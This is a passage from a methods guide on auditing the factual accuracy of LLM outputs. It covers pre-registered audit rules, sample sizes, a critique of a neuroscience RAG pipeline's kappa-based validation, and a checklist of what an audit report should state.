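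Before the review starts, the auditor should write down how to split text into claims, how to treat hedged and unverifiable claims, how many claims to review and what result would be acceptable. Otherwise, a laboratory can keep repeating the audit until it gets a result it likes. Suppose an agent's true error rate is 10% and the laboratory will release it if a sample of 30 independent claims contains no errors. The chance of passing a single audit is 4%. If the laboratory runs up to ten audits, changing the prompt between them in ways that don't affect the error rate, the chance of passing at least once is 35%.

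An audit applies to one version of the system. A new model may make different errors, a new prompt may change how the system words its claims, and a database update can add support for true claims that the verifier used to flag. The verifier's measured error rates may not hold for the new version either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing these rates for a different model can badly bias the result when the verifier barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

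A small repeat audit will catch only large changes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% requires about 430 independent claims in each of the two audits. Giving both versions of the agent the same tasks may help, as Gao and colleagues generally found in their translation data.

### A neuroscience review with 200 checked abstracts

Spencer (2026) followed many of these steps in *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*. The pipeline extracted 19 psychological themes, such as crew morale and fatigue, from logs of simulated Mars missions in the Utah desert. It then searched three databases for research on each theme. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 28,541 abstracts for four kinds of evidence: studies in realistic settings, links to brain activity, wearable sensors, and working brain-computer interfaces. The resulting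 table counts the supporting abstracts for each theme and kind of evidence, and low counts suggest gaps in the research.

For the audit, two reviewers labelled 200 abstracts, stratified by kind of evidence, without seeing the model's labels. The planned margins of error were 10 to 12 percentage points, presumably for each kind of evidence separately, because the margin for all 200 abstracts together would have been at most 7 points. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.95.

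The model did much worse at first. Its pooled kappa with the reviewers was 0.56, below the minimum of 0.65 that Spencer had set in advance for each kind of evidence. Spencer studied the disagreements and revised the prompt until agreement passed the minimum, and the pooled kappa reached 0.74. Setting the minimum beforehand was good practice, and the audit exposed a problem. But Spencer does not say whether the 0.74 comes from fresh abstracts. If it comes from the 200 that guided the revisions, it probably overstates how well the model did on the other 28,000. Setting aside half the sample for a final test would have avoided this doubt.

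Kappa also measures the accuracy of the table's counts only indirectly. The pipeline labelled about 1,500 abstracts per theme on average. If the model mistakenly found evidence of a brain-computer interface in just 1% of them, it would add 15 abstracts to a count that should be close to zero. When a count is small, a reviewer can read every abstract included in it.

Spencer did check for the opposite error where it mattered most, in the cells with a count of zero. An expert repeated the searches by hand for every such cell and found the same result. These searches used the same databases, so they could not reveal studies missing from them.

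Two reviewers also examined 100 of the abstracts that automatic filters had removed and found that 99 deserved removal. The Wilson interval for one error in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The filters removed 13,762 abstracts in total, so they may have wrongly discarded about 24 to 750. Even a number in the middle of that range, spread over 19 themes, could matter for themes with single-digit counts.

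An audit can also correct published totals. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of legally regulated data in decision-tree models, had a person review 1,000 of 19,405 papers without seeing the AI's labels. The study then multiplied one of its main automated counts by 0.415 to correct for the errors this review found. Such a correction improves the total but does not show readers which entries are wrong.

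### What an audit report must state

- The quantity measured, the claims it covers, and the versions of the model, prompt, verifier and databases.
- The rules for splitting text into claims and for handling hedged and unverifiable ones.
- How the auditor chose the outputs and claims, with the size of each group and the weights.
- The number of outputs as well as claims, and the design effect.
- Error counts for each group and severity class, and the method behind each interval.
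- Who the reviewers were, what they could see, how often they disagreed, and how they did on planted errors and known true claims.
- Which rules the auditor fixed in advance, any departures from them, and whether anyone used the sample to improve the system.
- The result from human labels alone, if the main estimate also uses the verifier's labels.
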